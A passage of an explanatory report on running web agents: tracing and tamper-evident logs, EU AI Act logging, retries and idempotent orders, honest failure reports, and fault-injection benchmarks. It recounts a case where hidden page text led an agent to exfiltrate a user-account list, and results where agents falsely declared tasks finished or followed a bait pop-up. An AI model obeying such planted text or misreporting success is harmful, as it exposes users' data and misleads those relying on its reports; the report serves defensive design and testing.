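| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%. With only three runs, the smaller differences could partly be due to chance, but the added time seems small. The paper does not report what the second model's analysis costs.

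The AgentSight paper also describes three cases. In one, the researchers told an agent to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with hidden text. The text made the agent read the computer's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged an attack because the actions did not fit the stated goal. In another case, a research agent called a search tool with wrong arguments, got an error and kept repeating the same call, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, six coding agents worked on one project, and AgentSight's 3,153 merged events showed agents waiting for one another because of locked files. These cases show that joining the two views can help explain a failure, but the paper does not report how often AgentSight misses one or raises a false alarm.

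The method suits coding agents better than web agents. The kernel registers a deletion when a coding agent deletes a file, but it registers encrypted data going to the same address whether a web agent clicks "Delete" or "Cancel" on the wholesaler's site. AgentSight could in principle decrypt a browser's traffic too, but this depends on the browser's encryption software, and Zheng and colleagues did not test a browser. For the shop, outside observation would mainly help detect when the agent does something other than browsing.

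### Which errors each layer misses

The shop can use five layers of evidence about the paint order, each closer than the last to what the wholesaler will deliver.

| Layer | What it shows | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's text | The agent's claims and stated reasons | Anything the model misread or made up |
| Screenshot | What the page displayed at one moment | Content outside the image; later changes; orders that fail after the confirmation page |
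| Page code | Labels, form values and the identity of each element | A pop-up covering the button; unlabelled buttons; a rejection by the site's server |
| Network traffic | The data the browser sent and what the site returned | Processing after the response; clicks that sent nothing |
| Back-end state | Whether an order exists, and for what | Why the agent placed it; whether the shop needed the goods |

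Most errors become visible when two layers don't match. The session that Han's model invented would look convincing in the agent's text, but it would have no matching network traffic. If the agent's report mentions 40 tins and the browser sent a quantity of 400, something went wrong between the model's choice and the submission of the form. If the browser sent 40 and the wholesaler's list shows 400, the fault is probably on the wholesaler's side, and the shop has evidence to use in a dispute. If all the layers show 400, the error can be found only by someone who knows that the shop needed 40.

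An HTTP 200 status code means that the request succeeded, not that the order did, yet it is perhaps the record operators are most tempted to rely on. The failed account switch in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* illustrates the problem. Many sites return 200 with a page reading "This item is no longer available". A site that has signed the agent out may redirect it to the sign-in page, which also loads with 200. The wholesaler may also accept an order at 2:05 and cancel it at 2:20 because the shop has reached its credit limit.

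Conversely, if the connection is lost, the trace may end with a timeout even though the order exists. To find out whether it does, the shop has to check the wholesaler's list of orders, preferably with software other than the agent, since the agent could misread the list as easily as any other page.

### Who writes the log, and who could change it

If the shop and its vendor disagree about who caused an order for 400 tins, the shop will want to know whether anyone altered the log. How easily that could happen depends first on who writes it. AgentTrace runs inside the agent's own process, so a fault in the agent can damage the log, and an agent that can edit files on the machine could edit the log too. AgentSight observes from outside the agent's code, which makes interference harder, but an agent with administrator rights could presumably switch it off. A log on the vendor's servers is safe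 from the agent's mistakes, but the vendor has an interest in what it contains.

"Append-only" can describe either how software writes to a file or a rule that the storage service enforces. AgentTrace only adds lines to the end of its files, but anyone with permission to edit them can still change earlier lines. Some storage services block every change or deletion until a set date, even by the account's owner, and only this kind of storage offers real protection in a dispute.

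A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same code. Each log entry gets a hash computed from its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the content of entry number *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. If someone changes "400" to "40" in entry 17, the hash of entry 17 no longer matches its content. Recomputing that hash changes the hash of entry 18, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting an entry from the middle or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

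Whoever controls the whole log can still change an entry and recompute the hashes that follow it, or delete the last few entries. The chain therefore protects the shop only if someone else holds a copy of a recent hash. For example, the vendor's system could email the final hash to the shop's owner at the end of each run. If the vendor rewrote Tuesday's log on Thursday, the new chain would not match the hash in Tuesday's email.

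Even then, the hash chain proves only that the log hasn't changed since the system wrote it. An invented session gets hashes as valid as a real one's, and the chain can't reveal a click that the harness never logged. To catch these problems, the shop needs a record from a party independent of the agent and its vendor, such as the wholesaler's list of orders or the bank statement.

### Storage, sampling and private data

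A complete trace takes little storage for one shop. If a screenshot takes half a megabyte, thirty steps a night add up to 15 megabytes, or about 5.5 gigabytes a year. An operator with 100,000 such runs a day would collect 1.5 terabytes daily and about 270 terabytes in six months, not counting page code or network traffic.

Large operators therefore often keep only a sample. If the system randomly chooses one run in ten to trace as each run starts, there is a 90% chance that it has no trace of a particular disastrous order. Tail sampling postpones the decision until the run is over, so the system can keep every trace that contains an error. This works well for crashes and timeouts, but a false success contains no error, so its trace will usually be discarded like that of any ordinary run. A better rule for web agents would be to keep the trace of every run that includes a state-changing action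 and sample the rest. OpenTelemetry also recommends that tools which upload content to separate storage do so whether or not the span is sampled.

Screenshots and page code contain more than the operator needs. When the agent signs in, the screenshot shows only dots in the password field, but the password may be in the page code, the model's prompt and the arguments of the typing tool. The harness can avoid this by filling in the password itself after the model has chosen the field, so the model and the log get only a placeholder. Personal data is harder to remove. Every screenshot from the laboratory portal in Schulz and colleagues' study could contain a patient's name and findings. Software that searches text for names or card numbers cannot find them in an image without first extracting the text.

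Wang, whose company TrueFoundry sells monitoring tools, describes a setting that strips inputs and outputs from exported traces but keeps the model's name, response times and token counts (a measure of how much text the model processed). The operator can share such a trace with little risk but cannot use it to work out what the agent ordered. Wang advises that before operators switch on content capture, they should decide what to filter, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may read it.

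How long the shop needs to keep a trace depends on how long errors take to be noticed. A double order will be noticed when the delivery arrives, but a wrong price may go unnoticed until the monthly invoice. But EU data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. The shop could delete screenshots after two or three months and keep order numbers, quantities and model versions for years, because these take up little space and contain hardly any personal data.

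### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some of this logging, but only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, for at least six months according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The website agentliability-eu.pages.dev gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26.

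No web agent has to comply with the logging requirement yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

Most web agents will never have to do this, because the Act classifies systems by what people use them for, and ordering paint is not a listed high-risk use. If the shop used a similar agent to screen job applicants on a recruitment site, the shop would be the deployer of a high-risk system and the agent's vendor would probably be the provider.

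Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those fields include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. Logs from other systems the article covers must provide traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the Act does not clearly settle whether a recruitment agent has to keep screenshots.

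*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs limited to inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors will not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. It contends that many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight, so the log should also record how people delegate to the system and supervise it. No court has confirmed this reading, but the argument is useful even for the shop. If the owner approves a basket, the trace should show what she saw and whether she changed anything, because otherwise nobody can later tell her mistakes from the agent's.

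### From a recordable error to a noticed one

Design analysis, the study of specifications and system descriptions, can establish what a record can contain. Reading OpenTelemetry's documents is enough to conclude, without running an agent, that a default trace will not show how many tins the agent ordered. Such negative conclusions are quite reliable, because nobody can find information that the system never stored.

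A trace without errors is weak evidence that the agent did the right thing. Suppose the agent mistakenly orders 400 tins. The screenshot, the browser's request and the wholesaler's list all show that quantity, every status code is 200, and no span contains an error. An alert triggered by errors will not go off, and the owner may read "Order placed" at eight and open the shop without noticing the mistake.

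In *Agent System Operations*, a survey of how to run agents reliably, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) say that conventional software for finding unusual patterns in logs is unsuited to failures specific to agents, such as hallucinations in planning. To catch the order for the 400 tins before the warehouse packs at six, a monitor would have to compare the order with what the shop needed. Only tests with real or planted errors can show how often a monitor catches such mistakes in time.

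## How an agent should handle failed and uncertain actions

Good logs help the owner after a run, but during the run the agent has to deal with a failed step on its own. Elnaffar and Rashidi sort web agents' failures by the stage at which they arise: observing the page, matching an intention to an element, executing the action, or deciding what to do. This helps engineers fix the agent, but it is less useful during a run because a missed click and an interrupted sign-in both count as execution failures. The agent can repeat the click, while the sign-in may need a code from the owner's phone.

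During a run, it makes more sense to sort failures by the response they need.

| Failure | Example | Response | Risk of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault | A product page doesn't load | Wait and try again | Empty shelves because of a ten-second fault |
| Lasting change to the site | "Checkout" is now called "Review order" | Read the page afresh and re-plan | A search for the old button until time runs out |
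| Unclear outcome | The connection drops after the agent submits the order | Check whether the order exists | Two orders, or none |
| Missing authority | The basket exceeds the spending cap | Stop and ask a person | A purchase the shop never allowed |

An error message does not always show whether a retry can work. HTTP separates client errors, which mean that something is wrong with the request, from server errors. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide for software engineers, explains that repeating the same request may work after a server error but not after a client error. There are exceptions because large sites copy data between servers with a delay, so a request that returns the client error "not found" may succeed a second later.

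How an agent should respond to an error depends as much on the action it was taking as on the error itself. A timeout while the agent opens a product page is a temporary fault, but the same timeout after it clicks "Place order" leaves it unclear whether the order was placed.

### Waiting and trying again

A timeout is the longest time software will wait for a response. Amazon's engineers first choose the share of false timeouts they will accept, such as 0.1%, and look up the waiting time that covers the other 99.9% of responses. The shop's vendor could do this with the durations in its traces. At thirty page loads a night, a rate of 0.1% means about eleven false timeouts a year. Most would be harmless, but one while placing the order would leave it unclear whether the order went through, so that step should have a longer timeout.

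After a timeout, the software should wait before it tries again, and wait longer each time. This is called exponential backoff. If the first wait is *b* and the longest allowed wait is *c*, the wait before retry number *k* is

*w*ₖ = min(*c*, *b* × 2ᵏ⁻¹)

With *b* = 5 seconds and *c* = 60 seconds, the waits are 5, 10, 20, 40 and then 60 seconds. The pauses protect the site, because immediate retries prolong a failure caused by overload. Amazon calls retries "selfish" because each one takes up more of the server's time to improve one client's chances.

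Backoff alone does not help if a thousand agents fail at the same moment, because they all retry together five seconds later. Engineers therefore add jitter, which randomly varies the wait. One common method picks a random wait between zero and *w*ₖ. Amazon also spreads out scheduled jobs, but gives each machine a fixed offset so any overload recurs in a pattern engineers can recognise. A vendor whose customers all want a run at 2:00 could start the shop's agent at 2:07 every night.

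An agent should not retry forever, even with long waits between attempts. Amazon Web Services' *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends limiting the number of retries or the total time spent on them. A time limit suits the shop well because nobody is waiting at the screen at two. The agent could make three quick attempts to open the site, try again at three and four o'clock, and still leave two hours before the warehouse packs.

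The limit on retries has to cover the whole system. Amazon describes a chain of five services, each of which tries a failing call three times, so one customer request becomes 3⁵ = 243 requests to the database. In a web agent, the harness may try a click three times, the model may see no result and ask for the click three times, and a scheduler may start the whole run three times, which makes 27 clicks. Amazon usually retries in only one layer. For a web agent, the best layer is probably the harness, because ordinary code counts reliably, but the harness has to report the number of attempts to the model.

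An operator with many agents can also use a circuit breaker, a rule that halts all calls after repeated failures. For example, once 20 of the last 100 runs on a site have failed, the breaker blocks new runs there. After a pause, it allows one test run and lifts the block if that run succeeds.

Amazon is wary of circuit breakers because they give a system a second mode of operation that is hard to test and can delay recovery. It prefers to limit retries with a token bucket. Each retry uses one token, and new tokens arrive at a fixed rate. When the bucket is empty, retries slow to that rate.

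Amazon's objection to circuit breakers is weaker for agents that spend money. Customers are waiting on Amazon's services, so halting everything hurts them. But if the wholesaler redesigns its checkout, a thousand agents that keep running may place a thousand wrong orders, which is worse than starting late. The breaker would have to count orders that fail a later check as well as error messages, since an order wrongly reported as successful produces no error.

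### When the confirmation never arrives

Suppose, for illustration, that agents submit 10,000 orders and 2% of the submissions time out. Of those 200 orders, 100 went through anyway and 100 did not.

| Rule after a timeout | Duplicate orders | Orders never placed |
|---|---|---|
| Always submit again | 100 | 0 |
| Never submit again | 0 | 100 |
| Read back, and submit again only if the order is absent | 0 | 0 |

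Read-back means checking the resulting state, here the wholesaler's list of orders, instead of relying on the confirmation message. In the last row, this check is assumed to be always right, and in all the rows, a second submission is assumed to work.

A new order may take a few minutes to appear on the list. If an agent checks for 200 orders, of which 100 exist, and 10 of those have not yet appeared, it will find 110 absent. Resubmitting all 110 places the 100 missing orders but also creates 10 duplicates.

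Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the order exists, *D* the cost of a duplicate and *M* the cost of a missing order. Submitting again is the better choice if

*p* × *D* < (1 − *p*) × *M*

Before the check, the probability *p* that the first order went through is 50%, so the agent should resubmit only if a missing order costs more than a duplicate. If the check finds no order, *p* falls to 10/110, or 9%, and resubmitting is better unless a duplicate costs more than ten times as much as a missing order. A duplicate order of screws probably doesn't cost that much, because the shop will sell them eventually, but a duplicate order of forty tins of paint in a special colour might. Waiting ten minutes and finding no order on a second check lowers *p* further, and the delay does almost no harm.

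The agent can also make the opposite mistake and take yesterday's order of forty tins for tonight's. If the wholesaler's form has a field for the customer's own order number, the agent can enter a unique reference each night and search the order list for it. It should open the list on a fresh page, because reloading the stalled page may submit the form again.

### Requests that are safe to repeat

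Software engineers prefer to avoid the problem by making repetition harmless. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard for how browsers and websites exchange messages, calls a type of request idempotent if sending it several times is meant to have the same effect on the server as sending it once. GET, which fetches a page, PUT, which replaces stored content, and DELETE are all idempotent. POST is not, and websites commonly use it for submitted forms, including orders.

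Under the standard, software should not automatically repeat a POST unless it knows that repeating that request is harmless or can detect that the original never took effect. Read-back is one way to detect this. The standard also advises against automatically retrying a failed automatic retry.

An idempotent request can still do harm. The first DELETE removes something, even though repeating it changes nothing more. Site owners also sometimes misuse HTTP methods. Fielding warns about sites that put actions in ordinary links, such as an address ending in "do=delete". An agent that opens such a link to see where it leads would delete the record.

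For requests that are not idempotent, Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a way to make repetition safe:

1. The client creates a unique key, usually a long random value, and attaches it to the order.
2. The server processes the order and stores the key with the result.
3. If the client hears nothing, it sends the same order with the same key.
4. The server recognises the key and returns the stored result without creating another order.

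If a retry arrives with the same idempotency key while the first request is still in progress, the server should reply with a conflict error. If the key arrives with different content, such as an order for 400 tins instead of 40, the server should reject the request. Servers may delete keys after a while, so a retry the next morning could count as a new order.

The proposal lists Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay among the payment companies that already use such a header. The proposal is still a draft, and its October 2025 version was valid only until 18 April 2026. Jena and Dalal note that a client cannot assume a server will honour the key unless the client already knows the server supports it.

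The shop's agent usually cannot use this method, because it clicks a button and the wholesaler's page builds the request. The harness could intercept the request and add a key, but the key has no effect if the wholesaler's server ignores it. The server normally treats a second click as a new order. *Retrying HTTP Requests*, a 2016 draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, classes repeated clicks as "user retries", separate from the automatic retries that HTTP's rules govern.

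Browsers and other software also sometimes resend requests on their own. In a later version of that draft, Nottingham concludes that a site that wants to avoid duplicates has to detect both kinds of retry in its own application. Some shops do this by putting a hidden number in the checkout form and accepting each number only once. A second click on the same page is then harmless, but an agent that restarts the checkout gets a new number and can place a second order. The agent generally cannot tell from the page whether such protection exists.

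An agent can choose actions that are safer to repeat. If it clears a quantity box each time before typing "40", doing this twice leaves 40 in the box, while clicking "Add 40 to basket" twice leaves 80 in the basket. A harness could prioritize actions that set a value over actions that add to one, and check the basket after each change.

### Compensating for steps that went through

A task can fail halfway, as when an agent orders paint from a wholesaler but then fails to book a van on a courier's site. A database would normally treat the two steps as one transaction, which either completes fully or changes nothing. The wholesaler and the courier do not share a database, so the agent needs another method.

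*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses a similar problem in databases, where long-running transactions held up shorter ones. It proposes splitting a long transaction into a series of shorter ones. The database guarantees that either they all succeed or compensating transactions correct the part already done. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ have succeeded and *T*₃ fails, the system runs *C*₂ and then *C*₁, where each *C* compensates for the *T* with the same number. For the shop, *T*₁ is the paint order, *T*₂ is the van booking and *C*₁ cancels the order.

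Compensation doesn't undo every effect of an action. Other customers can see the effect of the paint order as soon as it goes through, so another shop may find the warehouse empty and buy elsewhere before the agent cancels. The cancellation may also carry a fee, and on the web it isn't guaranteed to work and can time out just like the order. The agent should therefore take the hardest step to reverse last. If the courier allows free cancellation and the wholesaler doesn't, the agent should book the van before ordering the paint.

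Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to approve the action beforehand. Their system, GoEx, lets an agent act first and gives the person a way to undo the result. Where undo isn't possible, it limits the damage.

For calls to an API, GoEx looks up the reverse of each action in a table. If the table has no entry, a language model writes one, and GoEx records whether it worked. The GoEx paper describes this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once. Developers who need guarantees can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to those actions. Even a simple reversal can require extra information. To undo sending Slack messages, for example, the software has to know how many to delete.

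For databases, GoEx offers two kinds of undo:

- With reversal, the model writes a command that cancels out the original one. GoEx can test the pair on a small artificial database before the user confirms the change.
- With versioning, the database keeps the change provisional until the user accepts it. This guarantees a return to the earlier state but slows the system down.

The test for reversal has a weakness because the model also writes the artificial database. An error in how it interprets the data could affect the command, the reversal and the test.

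GoEx limits damage mainly by controlling which accounts an agent can use. If a user asks the agent to send a Slack message, it gets the user's Slack credentials but not their bank credentials. GoEx chooses the credentials by searching the request for the service's name, which is crude, but developers can substitute a better rule.

Patil and colleagues cover APIs, databases and files but not clicks on web pages. Versioning requires access to the database, which the wholesaler will not give the shop. The shop could still use a table of how to undo each action, such as removing an item that was added to the basket or cancelling an order before 6:00. The deadline for cancelling an order would pass before the owner reads her report.

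The researchers also suggest that services offer "dry runs", which preview the effect of an action without carrying it out. Many shops already have something close to this, a page that lists the products and total before the final button. The harness can compare that page with the agent's instructions before the agent places the order.

### Actions without an undo

Some effects remain whatever the agent does next:

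- **Disclosure.** Nobody can make a recipient forget an email or a website forget a card number. Deleting a message afterwards works only if nobody has read or copied it.
- **Physical work.** A van that has left has already used its fuel.
- **Other people's decisions.** If the agent cancels a builder's delivery by mistake, the slot may go to someone else within minutes.
- **Legal and financial commitments.** A refund returns the price of an order, but perhaps not the fees or the interest on an overdraft.
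- **Deleted data.** If the site keeps no copy, the agent cannot restore a record it never saved.

When an action is irreversible, the agent has to run its checks before it clicks. The harness should keep a list of such actions for each site and treat any unfamiliar button that changes state as irreversible.

### Choosing what to do next

These principles can be combined into a procedure for the shop's agent:

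1. **Find out whether the failed action could have changed back-end state.** If it could not, retry with growing waits until the limit. If the error persists, read the page afresh and go to step 3.
2. **If it could have changed something, read back before doing anything else.** If the order exists and is correct, continue. If it exists but is wrong, cancel it where the task allows this, and otherwise escalate. If it is still absent after a second look, and a duplicate would not be far more costly than a missing order, submit once more with the same reference. If the list won't load, escalate without resubmitting.
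3. **If the site has changed, re-plan from the current page.** Keep the same account, products, quantities and spending cap. If the new route would alter any of these, go to step 4.
4. **If the next step needs permission that the task did not include, stop and ask.** This applies to an explicit refusal by the site too, even if another route might work.
5. **If nobody answers by the deadline or the limits run out, stop.** Leave a known state and write a report.

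Software around the model should enforce the limits, the read-back and the stop. The model is better suited to judging whether a redesigned page still offers the same product. Elnaffar and Rashidi capped each run in their experiment at thirty steps and three errors, which is sensible for a test on a prototype shop. In production, however, a run that stops at step thirty may have just submitted an order, so the harness needs to check whether the order went through before it closes the browser.

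If the agent escalates a problem at 2 a.m., the owner will be asleep. She might accept a phone alarm for a possible double order of special paint but not for a missing box of screws. The shop should decide in advance which cases justify waking her and what happens if she doesn't answer by five. The agent's cleanup also needs limits. Emptying the basket, for example, could remove something the owner added herself the previous afternoon.

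These design principles need to be tested with agents. Amazon bases its advice on software services with predictable code, and Patil and colleagues describe GoEx without measuring how often its reversals work. Neither source shows how well a language model can tell a slow page from a redesigned one. Researchers can measure this by breaking websites on purpose.

### What an honest failure report contains

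When the agent stops, the owner needs enough information to act without reading the trace:

- the task, and which parts the agent did and did not complete
- the last state that the agent confirmed, when, and by what check
- anything that remains uncertain
- every state-changing action it attempted, with times and reference numbers
- retries, changes of route and cancellations, with their results
- the reason it stopped, including the original error message
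- the decision a person now has to make, and the deadline
- a link to the full trace

For a lost confirmation, the report might read: "I don't know whether the paint order went through. I clicked 'Place order' once at 2:05 for 40 tins, reference 1007-A, and then the connection was lost. The order list failed to load at 2:08, 2:20 and 3:00, so I did not submit again. Please phone the wholesaler before 6:00." The owner would then know not to place the order again herself without checking first.

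The agent's report has to distinguish "I confirmed that no order exists" from "I could not confirm an order". In the second case, "Order failed" could be false, because the agent does not know whether the order went through. To make the report depend less on the model's wording, the harness can fill in the times, quantities, references and results of checks from the trace, and leave only the explanation to the model. If the run crashes before the model writes anything, the harness can still send those facts, so the owner will at least know that the agent clicked "Place order" at 2:05.

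## Experiments that break or change the website

Fault injection means deliberately causing errors or changes in a test to see how a system responds. Netflix popularized the idea as chaos engineering by causing failures in its own running service. To test a web agent, researchers might cut the connection just after the agent submits an order, or add a product that looks almost the same as the right one.

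In a paired design, an agent does every task twice, once on the normal site and once on an altered copy, with the same instruction, starting data and definition of success. The difference between the two success rates measures the effect of the alteration. For example, if an agent fails 40 of 100 orders when researchers interrupt its connection and 35 on the normal site, the effect is 5 percentage points. Without the runs on the normal site, researchers would not know how much the interruptions contributed to the 40 failures. Agents behave differently from run to run, so a single pair is weak evidence, but chance differences mostly cancel out over hundreds of pairs.

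Most well-known agent tests do not allow this comparison. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) lists eight of them, including GAIA and τ-bench, and notes that none controls the type of fault, how long it lasts and whether another route exists.

### How BreakingWeb alters a site

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents BreakingWeb, a set of 519 task pairs on seven websites. The sites are working copies of Gmail, Amazon, Reddit, Booking and the share-trading site Robinhood, plus a patient portal and a site for online courses. The researchers alter these sites at four layers.

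| Layer | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Starting content | Data on the site before the agent arrives | Near-identical products, a phishing email |
| Server | How the site has stored its data | Scrambled dates, a hidden label |
| Network | Responses during the task | Delays, temporary errors, forged confirmations |
| Page | What the browser displays and how it reacts | A click with no effect, a pop-up over a button |

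Each change to the website must be repeatable, resemble a real failure and mainly require one kind of recovery. The agent must also be able to notice the change and work around it, or the result would depend on luck.

BreakingWeb scores each task by checking the back-end state against a list of required changes and a list of data the agent must leave alone. If the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, an agent fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five plus an unrelated message. An agent that falsely reports success therefore fails, but so does one that stops and accurately reports "I could not confirm the order", so BreakingWeb measures recovery and gives no credit for failing gracefully.

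Some altered tasks are also less fair than the rules suggest. In one, the agent has to add the cheapest electronics item, a $7.99 cable, to the basket. The altered site adds three similar cables at the same price, and the agent fails if it picks one of those, although the instruction asks only for the cheapest item. The site also ignores the first two attempts to add anything to the basket while reporting success, which is a much better test.

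### Success rates on normal and altered sites

Yin and colleagues tested six language models in the same open-source harness, browser-use, which turns each page into text.

| | Normal site | Altered site | Drop in points | Share of "finished" runs on the altered site that had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 27.6 | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 20.6 | 57% |
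| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 26.2 | 65% |
| Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 22.9 | 55% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 22.2 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 17.9 | 85% |
| People, first attempt | 76.4% | 66.4% | 10.0 | not measured |
| People, second attempt | 80.7% | 75.0% | 5.7 | not measured |

The six agents' success rates fell by an average of 22.9 points, and this drop does not depend on a few unusual tasks. Without the three most common kinds of alteration, each agent's rate still fell by 10 to 19 points. When the researchers generated new starting data for 56 of the tasks and tested two agents on three versions, the rate fell in all six comparisons.

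The researchers also report that the agents failed, on average, 49.4% of the tasks they had solved on the normal site. This figure probably exaggerates the damage, because the agents would also fail some of those tasks if they repeated them on the normal site. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 41.7% of the tasks it had solved, a loss of about 30 points. Its overall success rate fell by only 27.6 points, so it must have gained about 2.5 points on tasks it had failed before. Chance most likely explains that gain, and it must also explain some of the losses.

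Three of the models also ran in a harness that showed them only screenshots. They solved 10% to 34% of tasks on the normal sites, and their success rates fell by 4.6 to 17.9 points on the altered ones. The smaller drops don't mean these agents were more robust, since their success rates were much lower to begin with.

### The comparison with people

People did 140 of the task pairs, four for each combination of site and difficulty. They tried each task once and then again immediately after a reset. Different people did the normal and altered versions of a task, so nobody could benefit from having seen the other version. On first attempts, the alterations increased the median time by 8% and the number of clicks, keystrokes and other browser events by 27%.

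Yin and colleagues emphasise that the agents' drops were three to five times as large as people's drop on their second attempt. People's first attempt is the fairer comparison, because the agents kept no memory of earlier runs. The agents' drops were about two to three times as large as people's drop on that first attempt.

The human figures are also imprecise. Only four people, all research collaborators, did the main set of tasks, and their success rates on first attempts at normal sites ranged from 60% to 89%. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point drop would be about 10 points either way. People probably cope better than these agents, but the study cannot show precisely how much better.

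### Which kinds of recovery were hardest

Yin and colleagues label each alteration with the behaviour that recovery mainly requires. The averages below combine their results for the six text-based agents.

| Recovery required | Example of an alteration | Average drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking: leaving a blocked route and trying another | Temporary server error | 33.3 |
| Verification: checking the result of an action | False "Saved" message | 32.6 |
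| Grounding: identifying the right item | Near-identical products | 25.6 |
| Planning: putting steps in the right order | Hidden prerequisite | 15.7 |
| State tracking: remembering what is done | Reshuffled list | 14.3 |
| Patience: waiting or retrying at a suitable pace | Slow responses | 10.0 |
| Exploration: finding another way to act | Hidden button | 7.2 |

The last two rows are based on only about 25 and 37 tasks. Agents also did poorly on the exploration tasks when the sites were normal, so their scores had less room to fall.

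The labels in the table overlap more than they appear to. In one backtracking task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item on the Amazon copy. It submitted the return, received a forged success response and declared the run finished at step five without checking the order. It solved the same task on the normal site. The researchers attribute this failure to the missing check, so part of the large drop on backtracking may reflect a failure to verify.

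### Forged confirmations

In the change that caused this failure, the network layer at first does not pass the agent's request to the site's server. It returns HTTP 200 with content that looks like a success, and sometimes the page also displays "Saved". After a set number of attempts, requests go through normally, so an agent can recover by checking the basket or order list and trying again.

The six agents failed 354 of 504 runs with forged confirmations, or 70%. This is only slightly above their 67% failure rate across all altered runs, and it includes tasks they would have failed on a normal site, so it does not measure the effect of the forgery.

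The paper's appendices contain better evidence. The success rate fell by 51.5 points on tasks where the only alteration was a silent failure, and by 4.8 points on tasks where the only alteration was similar-looking items. Each drop comes from comparing the same tasks on normal and altered sites, but the two groups contain different tasks, so the researchers do not treat the contrast between them as proof of cause. In a separate check, they varied the number of ignored requests from zero to three, and the success rates of all three agents they tested fell with each additional ignored request.

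The agents already had instructions to verify that the task was complete before finishing. An instruction alone does not seem to be enough, which supports having the harness do the read-back. BreakingWeb did not test such a harness, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### How the failed runs ended

Yin and colleagues sorted the text-based agents' failed runs by how they ended. In 75% of the failures they classified, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. In 18%, it made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone. In the remaining 7%, it got stuck, for example by repeating the same click.

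These shares exclude 250 failed runs that fit no category, all from Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. These two models declared only about 65% of their altered runs finished. Including the 250 runs lowers the share that ended with a required change missing from 75% to 66%.

The "finished" column in the results table includes runs that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro declared almost all its runs on altered sites finished, and 54% of those had failed. In about 39% a required change was missing, and in about 14% the agent had changed something extra. The agent also failed 28% of tasks on the normal sites, so the forged and faulty pages did not cause all of the failures.

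The 75% figure is best read as an upper limit on false successes, because the classification counts the action that ends a run, whatever the final message contains. An agent that finished with "The order did not go through" would be classed with one that reported an order. Most of these runs were probably false successes, though, since the agents had a separate action for reporting that a task was impossible. A finer category, "misleading success", depends on a search for words such as "confirmed" in the agent's last reasoning, so it would also catch "could not be confirmed". The researchers acknowledge that the word search is brittle and rely on the broader class.

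Screenshot-only agents failed differently, getting stuck in 57% of their classified failures and wrongly finishing in 42%. Read-back would help them less at first, because they often cannot operate the page well enough to produce a result to check.

### Network and server errors in older agents

A year earlier, *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tested agents with much simpler faults. Its tool is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent's browser and the website. The proxy decrypts the traffic, passes it on or changes it, and encrypts it again. Researchers can use it on existing tests without modifying the agent or the site, and can specify which page should fail and how often.

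The researchers applied it to three established tests, using GPT-4o throughout. WebArena uses imitations of sites such as a shop and a forum, REAL uses replicas of popular sites, and WebVoyager uses live websites. For a network error, the proxy added a ten-second delay and displayed an error page. For a server error, it returned error code 500. In a further condition, the researchers instructed the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error.

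| Test | No faults | Server errors | Network errors | Network errors, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 30% | 2% | 41% |

On WebArena, the agent usually gave up early, taking 3.2 steps per task with network errors compared with 12.6 without faults. The WebVoyager agent took 24 steps instead of 17 but still solved almost no tasks. Its harness sends it to Google when a site fails, which helped with server errors but not when the connection seemed to be down.

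Telling the agents to refresh had uneven results. It restored nearly all the lost success on WebVoyager and less than half on WebArena. On REAL, the agent took 19 steps instead of 6 and solved about one task fewer. With server errors, the instruction raised success by 3.7 points on WebArena and 1.8 on REAL. The WebVoyager result is unclear because the paper's main text reports a gain of 0.25%, while its appendix shows a rise from 30% to 41%.

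The proxy could also delay the JavaScript that makes buttons and menus work. The agents did worse with this delay on WebArena and REAL, but it made little difference on WebVoyager. In another experiment on REAL, a pop-up advertising free bitcoin linked to an unrelated site. The GPT-4o agent clicked on it in 109 of 112 tasks. Some agents then continued their task on the wrong site, and one searched there for a laptop.

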